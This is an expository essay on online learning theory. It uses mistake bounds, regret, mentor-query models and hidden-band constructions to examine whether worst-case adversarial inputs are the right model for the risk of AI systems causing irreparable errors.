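# Whether worst-case adversarial input sequences are the right model for AI deployment risk

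## Online learning, catastrophes and the argument in question

Online learning is the branch of learning theory that studies systems which learn while they work. The system must act on each case before it learns the right answer. Researchers have proved many guarantees of good performance in this setting, but they have also proved that no guarantee is possible for certain quite simple tasks, because there are sequences of cases on which every learner keeps making mistakes for as long as the sequence lasts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) extends this kind of result to irreparable errors. It shows that a system with a supervisor must, in general, either consult the supervisor constantly or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a disaster.

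Theorems like these seem relevant to AI systems that answer strangers' requests, operate computers and spend money. A common objection is that they are less relevant than they seem, because the worst case in a proof is designed to defeat the learner, while most inputs to a deployed system are not. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what the proofs assume.

### One request at a time

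Suppose an assistant receives requests one at a time and must either act on or refuse each one. In each round it sees a request, decides, and then learns which decision was right. This continues for T rounds, where T is called the horizon. Sutherland and Hu (2025) describe this protocol in their lecture notes, *Online Learning*, as a game between a Learner and an opponent called Nature, who supplies both the inputs and the answers. They point out that the game is hopeless for the Learner without some limit on Nature, since Nature could always declare the opposite of the Learner's decision.

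The usual limit on the adversary is a target rule, a fixed but unknown mapping from requests to right answers. In the simplest version, the rule belongs to a class of candidates that the learner knows in advance. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, justify the fixed rule by treating the truth as a property of the world that does not change in response to predictions. The adversary may still choose difficult requests, but the right answers must follow the fixed rule.

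With i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) inputs, each request is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution, so tomorrow's traffic looks statistically like today's and no request depends on an earlier one. An adversarial input sequence can be any sequence. The word "adversarial" is a little misleading, because a guarantee for adversarial inputs covers every possible sequence, including the worst one, whether an enemy or an accident produced it. Many real processes fall between these two cases. Voitovych and colleagues mention the weather, the population of a city and the spread of a disease, where today's state depends on yesterday's although nobody is trying to mislead the forecaster.

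### Four rules and three requests

A very small class of rules is enough to show how much the source of the inputs matters. Suppose the assistant only ever receives three kinds of request, in rising order of danger, and knows that the target rule is one of these four:

| Rule | Reset a password | Send a payment | Delete the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Strict | act | refuse | refuse |
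| Lenient | act | act | refuse |
| Open | act | act | act |

The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 here because any single request can get either label, depending on the rule, but no pair can get all four combinations of labels. No rule acts on the more dangerous request of a pair while refusing the milder one.

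The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. The adversary opens with the payment. If the assistant acts, the adversary says the right answer was "refuse", which leaves Closed and Strict in play. Those two disagree about the password, so the adversary asks for a password reset next and again declares the assistant wrong. If the assistant refuses the payment, Lenient and Open remain, and the adversary uses the backups to force the second mistake. Either way the assistant errs twice, and a single one of the four rules fits all the answers it received. The assistant can avoid a third mistake by using a learner that Sutherland and Hu describe, which follows the majority of the rules still in play. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so at most one is left after two mistakes, and the Littlestone dimension is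 2.

A ceiling of this kind is called a mistake bound. It holds for every sequence consistent with some rule in the class, whatever its length. Nick Littlestone showed in the 1980s that the lowest mistake bound any deterministic learner can achieve equals the Littlestone dimension of the class, and *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) restates this result.

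The number of rules in a class is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of rules that each single out exactly one point on the real line, an infinite class whose Littlestone dimension is 1. An assistant facing such a class, with exactly one forbidden request, can act every time until its first mistake, which identifies the rule. If danger instead runs along a continuous scale and the target rule is a cut-off anywhere on it, the VC dimension is 1 but the Littlestone dimension is infinite. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the resulting split, in which finite VC dimension is enough for learning from i.i.d. inputs, while a finite mistake bound on adversarial inputs requires finite Littlestone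 dimension.

The adversary in the example is adaptive, meaning that it waits for each decision before choosing the next request. An oblivious adversary must write down the whole sequence before the first round. Plaut and colleagues note that the difference vanishes if the learner uses no randomness, because an adversary who knows the algorithm can work out every response ahead of time. A learner that randomizes does better against an oblivious adversary, who never sees its random choices, than against an adaptive one, who sees the past choices but not the current one. It still makes mistakes against an oblivious adversary. If the adversary picks one of the four rules at random and orders the requests to suit that rule, the assistant has an even chance of error in each of the first two rounds, so it makes one mistake on average.

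### What regret leaves out

Many problems have no finite mistake bound, and in many no rule in the class is perfect. Theorists then measure regret, the gap between the learner's performance and that of some reference. In the standard version the reference is the best single rule F has to offer with hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_t\neq y_t]\;-\;\min_{f\in F}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f(x_t)\neq y_t]$$

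The first sum counts the assistant's wrong decisions, and the second counts those of the best rule on the same requests. If the target rule belongs to F, the second sum is zero, so regret is the number of the assistant's mistakes. The usual goal is sublinear regret, which means Regret(T)/T, the average per round, goes to zero as T grows.

Suppose mistakes grow like the square root of T, the number of requests. After 10,000 requests the assistant has made 100 mistakes, an error rate of 1 per cent. After a million requests it has made 1,000 mistakes, but the rate has dropped to 0.1 per cent, so by the standard criterion it is learning well. When inputs are i.i.d., the optimal bound on mistakes still grows without limit, but very slowly. Voitovych and colleagues show that it is of order d log T for a class of VC dimension d.

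This is fine for a spam filter but not for an assistant that can delete a company's only backups, because one of those 1,000 mistakes may be one that no later good conduct makes up for. Plaut and colleagues define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle as well as harm to a whole society. They observe that the goal of sublinear regret tacitly assumes there are no catastrophes, since it allows any number of mistakes, however harmful, as long as the average regret shrinks.

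Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe how that assumption enters different models. In the simplest models, rewards are bounded, so no single action can lose more than a fixed amount. In models where actions change the situation, the theorist assumes either that the environment resets after each episode or that the learner can get back from any state to any other. Given one of these assumptions, trying everything is a sound way to learn. Liaw and Plaut drop the underlying assumption, and their own model is close to the act-or-refuse assistant. Refusing always earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose an unlimited amount. When the assistant refuses, it also learns nothing about what would have happened had it acted. This is harsher than the protocol above, where the right answer appears after every round.

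It is then hard to see how the assistant could ever learn which actions are ruinous. The "Heaven or Hell problem" illustrates the difficulty. One of two actions brings unbounded benefit and the other unbounded harm, and the learner can only guess because it can't tell them apart beforehand. It needs some further source of information.

### The mentor, and survival as a product

In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, that source is a mentor, a supervisor with its own fixed policy. In each round, the assistant either decides for itself or queries the mentor to learn what the mentor would do with the request, and then does that. It gets no other feedback. The model also assumes local generalization, roughly that an action the mentor approves for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one, so that an answer is useful beyond the request that prompted it.

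The objective changes too. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the assistant's action in round t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened before, and let $m_t$ be the same probability for the mentor's action. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting through all T rounds unharmed is the product of the per-round chances. Regret becomes a difference of two products:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}m_t-\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t$$

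Small, repeated risks lower a product far more than they lower an average. The following figures assume that the mentor is always safe and that the assistant runs the same small risk in every round, with the size of that risk depending on the horizon.

| Risk per round | Chance of no catastrophe, T = 10,000 | Chance of no catastrophe, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | effectively zero | effectively zero |
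| 1/T | 37% | 37% |
| 1/(T√T) | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The average risk goes to zero in all three rows, but the total goes to zero only in the last. Plaut and colleagues require the total to go to zero, which they call subconstant regret. They also require the number of queries to be sublinear in T, so that the assistant becomes self-sufficient. Without this second condition the problem would be trivial, because the assistant could be exactly as safe as its mentor by asking about everything.

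The guarantee alone does not make the assistant safer than its mentor. If the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, the mentor's chance of avoiding one throughout tends to zero, and even a reckless assistant meets the standard. The paper argues that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such person exists it may be better to do without the application. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) later extended the approach to environments where an action can permanently change what comes next, again with both regret and queries growing more slowly than T.

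### A bounded count or a bounded probability

A finite-catastrophe guarantee is a proof that catastrophes stay below a fixed bound however long the system runs. The phrase covers two different promises.

One possible guarantee is a bound on the number of grave errors. It suits harms that are irreparable for somebody but leave the system running, such as leaking a patient's records. A hospital might prefer a proof that this will happen at most twice ever to a proof that it will happen in a shrinking fraction of cases. Mistake bounds have this form, and so does the accounting of Blanchard and colleagues, who count wrong predictions separately from abstentions on ordinary inputs. The bound has to be fixed in advance, because a promise that the disasters will stop at some point, with no indication of when, is of little use to the people exposed to them. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020),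 for example, describes a learner that makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence, although no single number limits them for all sequences. The argument uses the fact that a strictly decreasing sequence of whole numbers must end but can start as high as one likes.

The other promise bounds the total probability that a single fatal event ever occurs. Christiano took this approach in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), which defines a catastrophe as something so bad that one is unwilling to let it happen even once. He scores an algorithm by its probability of catastrophic failure and the reward it collects if there is none. The product objective also falls in this category.

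An assistant can easily keep one promise without keeping the other. A mistake bound of 2 is very useful for the four-rule assistant if its mistakes are survivable, but useless if the first wrong deletion ends the company. The promises are linked when the expected number of catastrophes is small, since an expected number of at most 0.01 means the probability of having any is also at most 0.01. An assistant that refuses everything can keep both promises if refusal is always safe, so these models also penalize needless abstention, forgone reward or excessive queries.

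### The objection and the reply

The objection can now be stated in premises.

1. The impossibility proofs need inputs chosen to make the learner err.
2. For the most part, nobody chooses the inputs of a deployed AI system that way.
3. So the proofs are weak evidence about the risks of deployment.

Premise 1 is a claim about mathematics. It refers to the kind of adversary who opened with the payment and then picked whichever request the surviving rules disagreed about. *Online Learning* (2011), a paper on constrained adversaries, similarly describes the general method as proving a lower bound by exhibiting a "bad enough" distribution of data for the adversary to choose.

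Premise 2 is a claim about the world, and learning theorists have made versions of it. *Expected Worst Case Regret via Stochastic Sequential Covering* (2022) remarks that adversarially presented inputs may be "too pessimistic and restrictive" as a model of real prediction. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), the main reason for studying anything milder than the worst case is the gap between what VC dimension allows on i.i.d. inputs and what Littlestone dimension allows in the worst case. Voitovych and colleagues give the most general version, starting from the belief that simple, efficient mechanisms govern natural processes. They show that if some program can generate the inputs in polynomial time, a single algorithm achieves sublinear regret for any class of bounded VC dimension that contains the target rule. The algorithm does not need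 to know which program it faces.

However, some inputs do come from a process that selects for failure. People try to talk AI systems out of their restrictions, and other AI agents may benefit from a system's errors. A search or training procedure that ranks candidates by a score can also select the cases where the score is wrong, even if nobody intends harm. Christiano proposed searching for failures deliberately. Before each real episode, a second agent acts as the environment and looks for a situation in which the first agent behaves catastrophically. Each such situation it finds is added to the first agent's training data. He hoped that a good enough second agent would fail to find a catastrophe only when the real environment would also fail to produce one.

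## How a chosen sequence defeats a learner of finite VC dimension

Premise 1 is the claim that the impossibility proofs need inputs chosen to make the learner err. The standard test of this claim is a cut-off on a continuous scale. Suppose every request has a danger score between 0 and 1, and the right rule is to refuse any request scoring at or above some cut-off. The assistant knows all of this except the cut-off. Theorists call such rules thresholds, and they are the class mentioned earlier that has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

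### Asking at the midpoint

An adaptive adversary opens with a request of danger 0.5 and declares the assistant wrong, whatever it does. If the assistant acted, the right answer was "refuse", so the cut-off is at 0.5 or below. The next request has danger 0.25, the midpoint of the range in which the cut-off can still lie, and the adversary again declares the assistant wrong. Sutherland and Hu give this construction in their lecture notes. One possible run starts like this:

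| Round | Danger score | Assistant | Right answer | Range still in doubt | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | acts | refuse | 0 to 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | refuses | act | 0.25 to 0.5 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.375 | acts | refuse | 0.25 to 0.375 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | refuses | act | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 1/16 |

The assistant has been wrong all four times, yet the adversary has kept the promise that one fixed rule fits all the answers, since a cut-off of 0.35 would fit them. After 20 rounds, the assistant has made 20 mistakes and the range in doubt is about one millionth wide. The adversary can always ask about another midpoint because the scale is continuous.

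The adversary can use the same attack on other classes by planning its inputs as a tree. Each node holds an input, and the two branches below it are the two possible right answers. A class shatters the tree if every path from top to bottom agrees with at least one rule in the class. Starting at the top, the adversary waits for the learner's answer at each node and follows the opposite branch, so the learner errs once per level. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. For thresholds, the tree has a midpoint at every node and never ends.

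Littlestone also found a learner, the Standard Optimal Algorithm, that never makes more mistakes than this depth. For each input, it splits the surviving rules into those that would act and those that would refuse, and follows the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the decision is wrong, that group drops out, and the remaining rules have a dimension at least one lower than before. Otherwise both groups would shatter trees of the old depth, and joining those trees under the current input would give a shattered tree deeper than the old dimension allows. The majority-following learner from the four-rule example, known as the halving algorithm, is a cruder version that counts rules instead of measuring their dimension. It makes at most $\log_2|H|$ mistakes on a finite class of $|H|$ rules. Neither learner has a mistake bound for thresholds on a continuous scale.

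Thresholds are an ordinary case, about as simple as rules get. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) uses them to illustrate its remark that classes of finite Littlestone dimension are "somewhat contrived". A rule that compares a weighted sum of features with a cut-off has the same problem, since an adversary can vary one feature and hold the others fixed. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, people usually read Littlestone's theorem as a negative result for this reason.

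### A sequence written in advance

The adversary in the table reacts to every decision, but an adversary can force mistakes without constant access to the system. Before the first request, it can toss a fair coin for every round, let heads mean "act" and tails mean "refuse", and write down the midpoints that follow from the results. By round t, everything the assistant has seen depends only on the earlier tosses, whereas the right answer depends on the current one. Any learner, even a randomized one, therefore errs with probability exactly one half in each round and makes T/2 mistakes on average over T rounds.

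The coin tosses amount to the binary digits of a cut-off picked uniformly at random, and the inputs are the steps of a binary search for that cut-off. An honest technician trying to find the cut-off, with some way to tell which side of it a request fell on, would send the assistant the same requests.

This holds for many classes besides thresholds. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who must fix the inputs beforehand but reveals them one at a time. If the class shatters a tree of depth d, a deterministic learner still makes d mistakes, because the adversary can predict its decisions. Against a randomized learner, a random path down the tree forces d/2 mistakes on average. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proves that no adversary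 can force more mistakes than a random walk down a suitable tree does. On average, the best randomized learner makes half as many mistakes as there are steps in that walk.

*Online Learning* (2011), Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari's paper on constrained adversaries, proves a related result for regret. The adversary has an optimal strategy that ignores the learner's moves, whether or not its inputs are constrained. The proof relies on the objective being regret, so the result may not hold for every way of scoring catastrophes.

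The adversary must keep choosing inputs inside the range where the cut-off could still lie, but they need not be exact midpoints. Each input divides that range into two parts. If the cut-off is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, the assistant's best decision is to assume it lies in the longer part. The probability of error is then the shorter part's share of the range, which is 1/2 for a midpoint. If every input cuts off a tenth of the remaining range, the assistant makes an error every ten rounds on average, for as long as the sequence lasts. An input outside the range causes no error, because the correct answer is already determined.

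The adversary must also be able to place inputs as close to the cut-off as it likes. Suppose no request scores within 0.005 of the cut-off. An assistant that always bets that the cut-off lies in the longer part of the range still in doubt will then make at most seven mistakes, even against an adaptive adversary. Each mistake at least halves that range, and the range can't shrink below 0.005, because at least one of its ends is a request the assistant has seen. An eighth mistake would leave a range of at most 0.004. Rakhlin and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion in a different way, by showing that adding even an exponentially small amount of random noise to the adversary's choices makes a problem of infinite Littlestone dimension learnable.

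Premise 1 is therefore too strong if "chosen" means that somebody picks each input taking the learner into account. The premise is correct for an error rate of one half under the weaker reading that the inputs must approach the boundary of the target rule much faster than they would by chance.

### Reading the questions first

The halving attack does badly against a learner that can read ahead. In transductive online learning, the learner receives all the inputs before the first round, but not the answers. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) gives the example of an airport that knows its flight schedule in advance but not which days will be busy, and has to decide each day how many passport officers to put on duty. An AI system that works through a fixed batch of documents is in much the same position.

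In the coin-toss sequence, each new request moves to the side where the cut-off lies, so if the request after 0.5 is 0.25, the right answer to 0.5 must be "refuse". An assistant that knows how the adversary built the sequence can infer every answer but the last from the request that follows it, so it makes half a mistake on average instead of T/2 mistakes.

The adversary can force more mistakes with an order that reveals less. Hanneke and his co-authors use the midpoint, then both quarter points, then the four odd eighths, and so on, a list that is the same wherever the cut-off lies. Once the assistant knows the answers for one level, it knows the cut-off lies between two neighbouring points. Exactly one point of the next level falls between them, and the adversary can force a mistake there. Each level has twice as many points as the one before, so the adversary can force about $\log_2 n$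 mistakes with n inputs.

A cut-off can divide n scores in only n + 1 ways, however many cut-offs there are. If the assistant knows the scores in advance, it can run the halving algorithm on those divisions and make at most $\log_2(n+1)$ mistakes, which means at most 19 for a million requests. If it instead sees the coin-toss sequence one request at a time, it makes half a million mistakes on average.

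For a general class of VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma replaces n + 1 with a bound of $(en/d)^d$ on the number of ways the class can label n inputs, where e is about 2.718 and n is at least d. The halving algorithm then makes at most $d\log_2(en/d)$ mistakes. Hanneke and his co-authors combine this bound with the lower bounds to show that the number of mistakes an adversary can force with n known inputs is either n, of order log n, or constant.

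| Class of rules | Inputs revealed one at a time | All inputs known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite VC dimension | n mistakes | n mistakes |
| Finite VC dimension, infinite Littlestone dimension | n mistakes | order of log n |
| Littlestone dimension d | at most d | a constant, at most d |

The figures are for deterministic learners. In the top row, advance notice doesn't help because the class can label some set of n inputs in every possible way, so no answer gives any information about the others. In the bottom row it can help, but how much was an open question for about thirty years, until Chase and colleagues proved that the constant is always at least of order √d and, for some classes, no larger than that. A class that forces 10,000 mistakes in the ordinary game would still force at least on the order of 100 with advance notice.

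Thresholds are in the middle row, where advance notice makes the biggest difference. Rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off are also in that row, and *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024) gives the same drop for them, from mistakes proportional to T to the order of log T. Almost all the mistakes in the worst case therefore come from not knowing the next question, and very few from not knowing the rule. This supports the objection, because an assistant that has served ordinary customers for a year has a good deal of information about what tomorrow's customers will ask, even if it has never seen their actual requests.

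### Random requests

Assuming i.i.d. inputs means assuming that kind of knowledge. If the danger scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the cut-off is drawn uniformly from the same range and stays fixed once the rounds begin, we can calculate the exact chance of an error in round t.

By then there are t + 1 random points on the scale, namely the t − 1 earlier requests, the current one and the cut-off. The assistant is in doubt only if no earlier request lies between the current one and the cut-off, in other words if those two points are neighbours. Among t + 1 points there are t(t + 1)/2 pairs, of which t are neighbours, and since every pair is equally likely to be the one in question, the chance is 2/(t + 1). When the two points are neighbours, both are spread evenly over the range in doubt, and the assistant bets on the longer side of the current request. The shorter side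 takes up a quarter of the range on average, so the bet fails a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives

$$\Pr[\text{error in round } t]=\frac{2}{t+1}\cdot\frac14=\frac{1}{2(t+1)}.$$

No learner can do better than this, because the bet is the best available in every round. The expected number of mistakes over T rounds is the sum of these probabilities, which grows like half the natural logarithm of T.

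| Rounds | Coin-toss sequence of midpoints | Uniform random requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 6.7 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 10.2 |

The expected number of mistakes in the right-hand column keeps growing, although 6.7 in a million requests is very few and seems to favor the objection. Each thousandfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 3.5 mistakes, and the sum of 1/(2(t + 1)) over all t is infinite, so the expected number eventually exceeds any fixed ceiling. *Prediction with eventual almost sure guarantees* (2020) studies when a learner can achieve something weaker, a number of errors that is finite with probability 1 but has no ceiling fixed in advance. Thresholds with uniform inputs fail this test as well, because errors become rarer too slowly ever to stop.

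The two columns are closer than they look when mistakes are compared with what the assistant learns from them. After 20 midpoints, it has located the cut-off to within a millionth and made 10 mistakes on average. After a million random requests, it has located the cut-off to within about two millionths and made 6.7. Each halving of the remaining range adds an average of half a mistake on the chosen sequence and about a third of a mistake on the random one. The assistant makes mistakes while finding the cut-off in either case, and the adversary mostly changes the pace. The chosen sequence reveals another binary digit of the cut-off in every round, whereas random requests reveal another only after the number of rounds has doubled.

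For premise 1, this means that a high error rate requires special inputs, but having no limit on total mistakes does not. The table is good news for someone who cares about the average error rate. But a guarantee of finitely many catastrophes requires a fixed limit on mistakes, and random inputs don't provide one either, at least when requests can fall arbitrarily close to the cut-off. If there is a clear gap around the cut-off, the limit of seven mistakes from the earlier example applies to random requests too.

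### Real inputs are finite strings

One objection is that computers receive strings of limited length, not real numbers. A finite set of inputs allows only finitely many rules, so the Littlestone dimension is finite and the halving algorithm makes a bounded number of mistakes. A million rounds of midpoints would require danger scores with about a million binary digits, and nobody sends scores that long.

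I think this reply is right for a single danger score. A standard 64-bit floating-point number can take fewer than $2^{62}$ values between 0 and 1, so an assistant using the halving algorithm makes at most 61 mistakes in total. An adversary sending one request per second runs out of midpoints in about a minute.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, calculated exact figures for a slightly harder case, rules that hold only inside a band, like an alarm that goes off when a reading lies between two limits. With 4,095 possible readings, an adversary can force 22 mistakes on the best deterministic learner. Daga and Ramu also simulated ordinary conditions, with a random band and readings in random order. The learner that is optimal in the worst case then made about 11 mistakes on average. A more natural learner, which predicts no alarm until one has occurred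 and then searches for the two limits separately, made about 8, although its worst case is 23. The worst case here is about two or three times the average, so it doesn't wildly exaggerate the number of mistakes in ordinary conditions. Preparing for it has a drawback, though, because the learner that makes one fewer mistake in the worst case makes about three more on average.

Language is a different matter, because the number of possible prompts is so large. The Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma applies to the whole set of N possible inputs just as it does to n known ones, so for any class of VC dimension d the halving algorithm guarantees

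$$M\le d\log_2\frac{eN}{d}.$$

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) allows $N = 100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, so $\log_2 N$ is about 16,610. With a VC dimension of $d = 10$, the upper bound of $d \log_2 N$ is about 166,000 mistakes.

In effect, the ceiling is d times the number of bits in a prompt, so prompts a hundred times longer raise it to more than 16 million. A VC dimension of 10 is very small, and a larger one raises the ceiling too. A weighted sum of 1,000 features with a cut-off has VC dimension 1,001, which also puts the ceiling above 16 million for the original 1,000-token prompts.

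In general, even a better learner would not make far fewer mistakes than the formula allows. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) describes a class that divides a finite set of N inputs into d blocks and puts a separate threshold in each, so that the adversary can run d binary searches one after another. The Littlestone dimension is then of order $d\log(N/d)$, close to the formula's upper limit. Daga and Ramu give exact results for rules made up of several bands. Rules with five bands have VC dimension 10, and by their results an adversary with $10^{5000}$ inputs to choose from can force more than 166,000 mistakes, within about a dozen of the halving algorithm's guaranteed maximum.

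Whether 166,000 mistakes is a lot depends on their consequences. Over a billion requests, it is an error rate of less than 0.02 per cent. Filmus and colleagues similarly remark that forced mistakes would be tolerable if the adversary needed a thousand examples to force each one. But a low average is not reassuring when the mistakes are catastrophes in the sense of Plaut and colleagues, because even one may be unacceptable.

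The halving algorithm is also infeasible at this scale, since it would have to take a vote among up to $2^{166{,}000}$ rules in every round. Sutherland and Hu warn that the Standard Optimal Algorithm may be very hard to implement too.

The strongest defence of the finite-string objection is that the classes which reach the ceiling are artificial. Applying five bands to prompts would mean putting every possible prompt in some order, say alphabetical, and forbidding up to five stretches of the list. Nobody would write a safety rule like that, and the rules people do care about probably have structure that makes them far easier to learn. That may well be true, but a guarantee that relies on this structure would have to state what it is and give some reason to believe that the target rule has it. The fact that prompts are finite does not help with either.

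## When catastrophe is unavoidable even with random inputs

The structure of the target rule matters even more when a single error can be fatal. Some learning problems then become hopeless even though every input is drawn at random from one fixed distribution and nobody chooses inputs to defeat the assistant. Plaut and colleagues prove two such results in a model where the assistant can ask a mentor for help.

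### Where the worst case can be

In their model, the assistant's survival depends on the inputs, on the target rule (here the mentor's policy) and on the cost of an error, meaning the chance that a wrong action causes a catastrophe. A theorist can make any one of these as bad as possible while keeping the others mild. In symbols, the goal of subconstant regret is

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\;\sup_{\mu,\,\pi^m}\;\mathbb{E}[R_T]=0.$$

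Here $R_T$ is the regret defined earlier, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over $T$ rounds minus the assistant's. The mentor's policy is $\pi^m$, and $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance that action $y$ on input $x$ in round $t$ avoids catastrophe. The sup means that the condition must hold for the worst $\pi^m$ and $\mu$ the model allows, while $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything random, including the inputs if they are random. In that case, the condition is still worst-case over $\pi^m$ and $\mu$, but an objection about adversarial inputs doesn't apply to either.

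### A fatal band that the queries miss

Suppose the danger scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, about the mildest inputs in learning theory. The mentor acts on every request except those in one band of scores, which it refuses. The assistant knows that there is a single band but not where it is, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. That includes refusing a request the mentor would act on, such as one to shut off a leaking gas pipe, so the assistant can't avoid catastrophe by refusing everything. Such rules have VC dimension 2, so they are easy to learn from i.i.d. inputs in the ordinary sense.

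Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries is sublinear in T, the worst-case chance of catastrophe tends to 1 as T grows. They divide the scale into f equal sections and place the band on one of them at random. A query in one section reveals only whether the band is there, so looking for it is like opening boxes to find a prize. After queries in g sections, the probability that the band is still hidden is

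$$\frac{f-1}{f}\cdot\frac{f-2}{f-1}\cdots\frac{f-g}{f-g+1}=\frac{f-g}{f}.$$

While the band is hidden, the assistant has no reason to treat one unqueried section differently from another. If it acts in all of them, it fails as soon as a request falls in the band. If it refuses in one of them, it fails unless it has picked the right section by luck. Knowing that it has survived so far wouldn't help much, because an assistant that always acts also survives until a request falls in the band.

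The number of sections has to be much larger than the number of queries, so that the queries probably miss the band, and much smaller than the number of requests, so that some request probably lands in it. Plaut and colleagues choose f close to $\sqrt{gT}$, which is between the two, and show that the chance of catastrophe is at least

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{f-g}\right)\left(1-\frac{g}{f}-e^{-T/(16f)}\right).$$

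For a million requests and 1,000 queries, f is about 31,600. The probability that the queries find the band is at most 3.2 per cent, the exponential term is 13.9 per cent, and the first factor is practically 1. The chance of catastrophe is therefore at least about 83 per cent.

The true figure is higher because the exponential term greatly overestimates the chance that no request lands in the band. That chance is about $e^{-T/f}$, less than one in a trillion, and using it raises the bound to about 97 per cent. With 100,000 sections instead of 31,600, the bound is about 99 per cent. Even an assistant that asks about one request in ten (100,000 in all) has roughly a two-thirds chance of disaster if the band has the least favourable width.

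### A new band for every horizon

The band is different for each horizon T. It takes up one section, and the number of sections increases with T, so the band narrows as T grows.

For any fixed band, an assistant could do well by asking about the first √T requests. If it found the band, it would then ask only near the edges, and if it didn't, it would act on all the remaining requests without asking. Suppose the band covers 1 per cent of the scale and there are a million requests. The probability that the first 1,000 all miss the band is about 0.004 per cent, and if they don't, settling the two edges takes at most 28 more queries on average. The risk from any fixed band goes to zero as the horizon grows, but for every horizon there is some band on which this assistant would probably fail.

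The same difficulty arises over the finite number of rounds that a deployed system runs, so the result is not an artefact of taking limits. Suppose one kind of request makes up a fixed share of the traffic and is fatal if the assistant handles it in the usual way. The table shows the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen queries include no request of this kind, and the chance that a million requests include at least one.

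| Share of requests | Missed by 1,000 queries | Occurs in 1,000,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | practically certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 63% |

A wide range of requests falls between the top and bottom rows, too rare for the mentor to have seen but common enough to appear in deployment. Whether a real deployment receives fatal requests in that range is an empirical question, even when no adversary chooses the inputs.

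### Asking only where past answers leave doubt

A cut-off is much easier for the assistant than a band, even if errors are just as catastrophic. Suppose the inputs are again uniformly random, and the mentor acts on scores below a cut-off and refuses the rest. The assistant then needs to ask only when a request's score lies between the highest the mentor has accepted and the lowest it has refused. Past answers settle every other request, so the assistant never makes an error.

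This takes very few queries. The chance that the request in round t is in doubt is 2/(t + 1), by the calculation given earlier for random requests. The expected number of queries is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{2}{t+1}\approx 2\ln T-0.85,$$

or about 27 in a million rounds and 41 in a billion. An assistant that guessed in those 27 rounds instead of asking would be wrong in a quarter of them, which gives the 6.7 mistakes found earlier.

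In the halving sequence, every request falls inside the range still in doubt, so the same assistant has to ask in every round. If coin tosses determine the midpoints, no assistant could do better, because each round without a query gives it a 50% chance of surviving. An assistant that skips ten queries has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving.

Asking when in doubt would also keep the assistant safe from the hidden band, but it would have to ask far more often. Until it has found the band, any score it has not asked about might be inside, so it would go on asking until a request landed there. If the band was extremely narrow, it might never stop. The two problems differ in how much the assistant learns from one answer. When the mentor accepts a request under a cut-off rule, the assistant can infer that every lower score is acceptable too, but under a band rule it learns almost nothing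 about other scores. The usual dimensions don't capture this difference, since both classes have a small finite VC dimension and an infinite Littlestone dimension.

Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) study a similar choice for classifiers built on language models in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*. Their inputs are i.i.d., and the agent either calls an expert, at a cost, or guesses without feedback. The aim is to minimize regret, so wrong guesses are weighed against the cost of calling the expert, and some are acceptable.

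### What an answer is worth nearby

The hidden band is dangerous because an answer about one request is useless for the request next to it. Local generalization is the assumption that excludes this. Formally, Plaut and colleagues require a constant L > 0 such that, for all inputs x and x′ and every round t,

$$\left|\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x)\big)-\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x')\big)\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

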